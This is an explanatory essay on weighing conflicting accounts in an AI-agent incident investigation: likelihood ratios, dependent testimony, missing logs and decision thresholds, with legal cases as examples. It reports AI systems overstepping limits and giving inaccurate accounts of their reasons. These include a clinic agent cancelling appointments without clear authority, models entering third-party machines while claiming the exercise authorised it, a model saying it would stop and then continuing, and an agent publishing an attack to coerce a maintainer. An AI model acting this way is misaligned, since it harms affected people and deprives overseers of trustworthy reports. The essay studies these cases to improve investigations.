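An investigator can obtain every record and still have to choose between conflicting accounts. Suppose the developer hands over the clinic's transcript and lets the investigator question the agent partway through a rerun. The investigator asks why it isn't checking with anyone, and the agent replies that it has permission to cancel appointments by itself. The patients' lawyer calls this an excuse. The transcript doesn't record beliefs, so it can't show whether the agent believed it had permission.

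### Five steps

1. Fix the question. Whether the agent believed it had permission is a different question from whether it had permission, or whether the clinic should have given it.
2. List the accounts that bear on that question. The patients know a great deal about Thursday, but nothing about this.
3. Ask how each account came about: who or what produced it, when, from what information, and with what to gain.
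4. Check whether the accounts are independent or whether one repeats another.
5. Look for a test whose result depends on which account is right.

It is easy to mistake which question a piece of evidence answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of how probability theory applies to trials, separates claims about where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether they are guilty. A DNA match bears directly only on where the trace came from. At the clinic, the booking log shows that somebody or something used the manager's login. Showing that the manager made the cancellations takes more evidence, and showing negligence takes more still.

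Confusion about the question affected a British murder case. A jury convicted Barry George of killing the television presenter Jill Dando after investigators found a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. The jurors heard that the particle was unlikely to be there unless he had fired the gun. An expert later put the chance of finding it at 1 in 100 whether he had fired or not, which made it worthless as evidence, and George won his appeal. But a study of the trial transcript found that the expert had switched between asking whether George fired the gun and asking where the particle came from. The appeal may still have reached the right result, since a second jury acquitted him.

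### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if the claim is false

The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and makes no difference if the ratio is 1.

People often consider only one of the two probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prosecutor points out that only 3% of children who have not been abused rock back and forth. If 3% of abused children also rock, the rocking is no evidence of abuse. The forensic scientist Ian Evett, quoted on slides from NIST, the US standards agency, gives the rule as "consider the probability of the evidence, given the proposition". The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European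 guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute had used likelihood ratios in all its work since 2010. Its examiners usually express the result in words, such as "much more probable".

To update an earlier opinion, the investigator multiplies:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as a probability of 80%, because 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

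### Did the agent believe it had permission?

Suppose the investigator starts at even odds. An agent that believed it had permission would very probably say so when asked, with a probability of 0.9. An agent that didn't believe it might well give the same answer, with a probability of 0.7, because it is the natural reply. (All these figures are invented.)

The investigator then reruns the agent from just before the first cancellation, adding a line to its instructions that says it has no authority to cancel appointments without the manager's approval. If the agent originally cancelled because it believed it had permission, it should usually not cancel this time. If it had ignored whether it had permission, it should usually cancel anyway.

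| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
| The agent says it had permission | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 56% |
| It then stops in the reruns | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 84% |
| Or it carries on in the reruns | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 24% |

The rerun counts for much more than the agent's answer because the two kinds of agent would talk alike but behave differently.

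Asking the agent what it would do in the rerun is a poor substitute for doing the rerun. When Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those 225 cases, it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan.

The 84% also assumes that an agent that didn't believe it had permission knew it needed approval. The agent may instead never have considered the matter, as Opus 4.7 almost never did. Such an agent might well stop once its instructions mentioned permission, say with a probability of 0.7. If both possibilities are equally likely, the chance of stopping when the claim is false rises from 0.2 to 0.45. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to about 1.8, and the probability that the claim is true falls to 70%.

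Another rerun could help separate these possibilities. The investigator could add a line that raises the subject of permission without saying whether the agent has it, such as "Some actions need the manager's approval." An agent that had never thought about permission might now ask for it, while one that was confident of having it would probably carry on.

### When one account repeats another

Suppose the clinic tells the newspaper, "Our agent believed it had permission." If the clinic is relying on the agent's answer, it would have said this whether or not the agent had believed it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 56%. An investigator who counted the clinic as a second witness would raise it to 62%, and one who also counted the newspaper would raise it to 68%, without any new evidence.

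The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of two security cameras aimed at one spot. If the first camera films a stranger who looks like the defendant, the second probably will too, so the second recording adds little or no evidence.

Two other sources repeated parts of Anthropic's first account of its incidents, but all three versions depended on what the models had written. Anthropic reported that Claude had treated real systems "as part of the exercise", Willison (2026) quoted that passage the same day, and Axios repeated the claim about what Mythos 5 believed.

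Accounts that repeat the same mistake may share a source. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* gives 90 minutes for the malicious package, a figure Anthropic corrected a day after publishing it. noze credits Anthropic, but even if it hadn't, the wrong figure would have suggested that noze had not timed the attack itself.

Treating linked events as independent can have serious consequences. At Sally Clark's trial for murdering her two baby sons, a paediatrician put the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He multiplied that figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. But a family's genes or surroundings may make a second death more likely after a first. The jury also needed to compare the chance of two sudden infant deaths with the chance of a mother killing two of her babies, which is extremely small too. The jury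 convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

An investigator could make the same mistake by asking the clinic's agent for its reason ten times and counting each answer as separate evidence. Applying the ratio of 1.29 ten times would raise the claim's probability above 92%. But the ten answers come from one model reading one transcript, so they mostly show how consistently the model gives that answer.

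The clinic can still contribute facts of its own. If the manager remembers telling the agent in March to handle cancellations alone, that is new evidence, and the agent's memory or an old transcript may confirm it.

### When the log is missing

An investigator can treat a missing log the same way, by asking how likely it is that the log would be missing if its contents were damaging, and how likely if they were harmless.

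Suppose the developer deletes every transcript after 30 days and the first patient complains in the third month. The transcript would be gone whatever it contained, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But suppose the developer deleted it two days after receiving a letter from the patient's lawyer. If a company would do that 20% of the time with a damaging transcript and 2% of the time with a harmless one, the ratio is 10. If the probability that the transcript was damaging started at 50%, it rises to about 91%.

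Lawyers call this kind of conclusion an adverse inference, meaning that the court infers that missing evidence would have hurt the party that controlled it. In a recent example involving an ordinary chatbot, an Alabama lawyer filed a brief with four quotations that the judge could not find in the cases cited. The lawyer said that AI had not written "a single word" of it. On 20 April 2026 the judge ordered him to produce his ChatGPT history. Three days later he cancelled his account and took a $5.27 refund, then told the court that the account "has been deleted" and that he had tried to recover it.

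In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, OpenAI's emails showed the true sequence of events. The judge found bad faith and inferred that the lawyer's ChatGPT history would have shown ChatGPT generating the quotations. The lawyer never admitted this, but he would have had every reason to keep the history if it had supported his denial.

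A careless loss, by contrast, may count a little against whoever was responsible, because people probably take slightly better care of records that help them, but it does not justify a presumption that the lost record was unfavourable. Before December 2015, US federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligence could justify an adverse inference, as *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains. The amended rule settled this for electronic records by requiring intent, but left the law on physical evidence unchanged. The drafters reasoned that even gross negligence does not logically suggest that the lost record was unfavourable, which is nearly right, apart from the slight difference in care.

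In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied this rule to a missing police video. Richard Hoffer said that officers in Yonkers, New York, had used excessive force when they arrested him. One officer testified that he had tased Hoffer twice but that the video of the first discharge "had somehow been overwritten". The trial judge refused to tell the jury that it could hold the loss against the officers. He doubted that the video had ever existed, and he noted that the officers had not tried to hide that there were two discharges. The appeals court upheld his decision and also held that a party seeking such an instruction has to prove intent only to the usual civil standard.

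An investigator first has to establish which logs exist, and a company's answer is another account to weigh. News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI over copyright, asked a court to penalise the company for allegedly mischaracterising its stores of chat logs. They argue that OpenAI already had searchable logs without identifying details, and that its statements forced them to accept the sample of 20 million conversations. This is one side's allegation, but it shows why an investigator who requests "all relevant logs" should also ask for a list of every system that keeps them.

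### Should one kind of account come first?

Investigators can't always trust one kind of account over the others, even logs, which are recorded before any dispute begins and can't be distorted by memory.

In Hoffer's case, an investigator who simply preferred the taser's log to testimony would probably have got the number of discharges wrong. The log recorded only one discharge during the arrest, lasting eight seconds, but Hoffer and the officer both testified to two. Their agreement is strong evidence because they had opposite interests and disagreed about much of the rest of the arrest. The trial judge suggested that both discharges might have fallen within the same eight seconds, in which case the log was accurate but easy to misread. In the Post Office scandal, the same preference for computer records over testimony helped to convict innocent people.

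An investigator asking why an agent acted could reasonably start with the agent's own explanation, because it is the only account that states a reason and Anthropic still trusts models' words more than its other methods. But a model can give more than one explanation. When Anthropic asked the early version of Opus 4.6 what authority it had to enter other people's machines, the model replied every time that the exercise authorised it. Asked what the machines were, it never answered that they most likely belonged to unrelated third parties. Yet in three places in the original run, it had reasoned that they might. Putting the explanation first doesn't settle which of these an investigator should believe. Rerunning the incident with edited evidence might have helped, but Anthropic did not do this.

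The argument for putting affected people first is partly that they have less power. They suffer the harm while somebody else usually holds the records, and institutions have often been too slow to believe them. That is a good reason to hear them early and take their account of the harm seriously, but not a good reason to prefer their view of what an agent was trying to do.

After an AI agent published an attack on Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, he wrote in the introduction to his post about its operator that the agent had written the attack "autonomously", although he put the probability of that at only 75%. In a research post on misbehaving agents, Anthropic (2026) states as fact that the agent published the piece "to coerce him into reversing the decision". That closely matches Shambaugh's reading and may well derive from it, so it shouldn't count as confirmation. If investigators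 always put victims' accounts first, they would treat his reasonable hypothesis about the agent's motive as a finding without testing it.

Investigators can also use no fixed ranking and judge each account by the question at hand and how the account was produced. This is the most accurate approach when they have the time and discipline for it, because the same log can be excellent evidence of when an agent acted and no evidence of why. However, it does little to prevent mistakes when investigators are in a hurry. Anthropic published its first report nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, calling it the company's "current understanding". A simple rule against reporting an agent's belief on its word alone would have prevented the claim that Anthropic later withdrew.

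The best approach is probably to adopt a few default rules, rather than a general ranking of accounts, before reading the evidence. An investigator could depart from a default but would have to write down why.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

Many of the probabilities that investigators assign to conflicting accounts are subjective and can look arbitrary. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo have raised this concern about probabilities in trials. One response is sensitivity analysis, in which investigators try a range of plausible numbers to see whether the conclusion changes.

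The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a paternity case in which about one unrelated man in 1,121 would have matched the child's genes. Anyone who gave the defendant at least a 0.8% chance of being the father before the test should have given him more than a 90% chance after it. The parties could disagree widely about the starting probability and still reach the same verdict.

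The evidence at the clinic is weaker. In the table below, the agent's answer has a ratio of 1 and the rerun a ratio of 2 in the weak case. In the strong case, these ratios are 2 and 8. The middle column uses the original figures. In all three cases, the agent stops in the reruns.

| Probability beforehand | Weak evidence | Original figures | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 80% |
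| 50% | 67% | 84% | 94% |
| 80% | 89% | 95% | 98% |

The claim is more likely than not in every case but one, so an investigator could reasonably report that the agent probably believed it had permission. Reporting this as certain would be a mistake, because several plausible starting points give probabilities well below 90%.

Investigators can also replace some guesses with measurements. They could give the model practice tasks, some with instructions that clearly grant permission and some with instructions that clearly refuse it, and count how often it claims to have permission in each group. These tests would show whether 0.7 is a sensible estimate of how often an agent claims permission when it has no good reason to think it has it, though they can't measure belief directly.

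The law professor Laurence Tribe raised a different concern in 1971, that formulas and decimal points would lead jurors to see their role as mechanical. Investigators face a similar risk, because a reader may take "84%" for a measurement. A range stated with its assumptions is less likely to mislead. Other scholars prefer to ask, without using numbers, which version of events best explains the evidence. That approach still requires rival explanations and evidence that fits one better than another, so most of the five steps would stay the same.

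Writing down a guess as a number makes it easier to criticise. The patients' lawyer can object that 0.7 should be 0.85 and work out how that changes the conclusion, but can't do that with an investigator's unexplained impression that the agent was sincere.

### Who should bear the cost of doubt?

People who agree on a probability may still disagree about what to do, because the right decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. In the simplest version of this calculation, a court should convict only if the odds of guilt are higher than the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability of guilt must be above 90%. The threshold falls to 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case.

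Suppose the clinic judges that keeping an agent that acts without believing it has permission would be four times as bad as withdrawing one that had made an honest mistake. It should then withdraw its agent if the probability that the agent didn't believe it had permission is above 20%. The original calculation put this probability at 16%, so the clinic would keep the agent. Allowing for an agent that had never considered permission raised it to 30%, so the clinic would withdraw the agent. A court deciding whether to punish somebody would need much stronger evidence.

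Missing logs can be a reason to resolve doubt against the developer even when their absence is not evidence of what happened. Suppose the developer accidentally loses the transcript. If the patients must prove their case without it, they bear the consequences of a loss they could not have prevented, while the developer could have kept a second copy cheaply. That is a good reason for presumptions like those in the new EU product liability directive. They will sometimes make a blameless company pay, but they also give companies a reason to look after their records.

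An investigator trying to prevent another mix-up should not treat such a presumption as a finding. A court may presume that the agent was defective and order the developer to pay, but if the fault was in the booking system's search, fixing the agent could leave the next clinic with the same problem.
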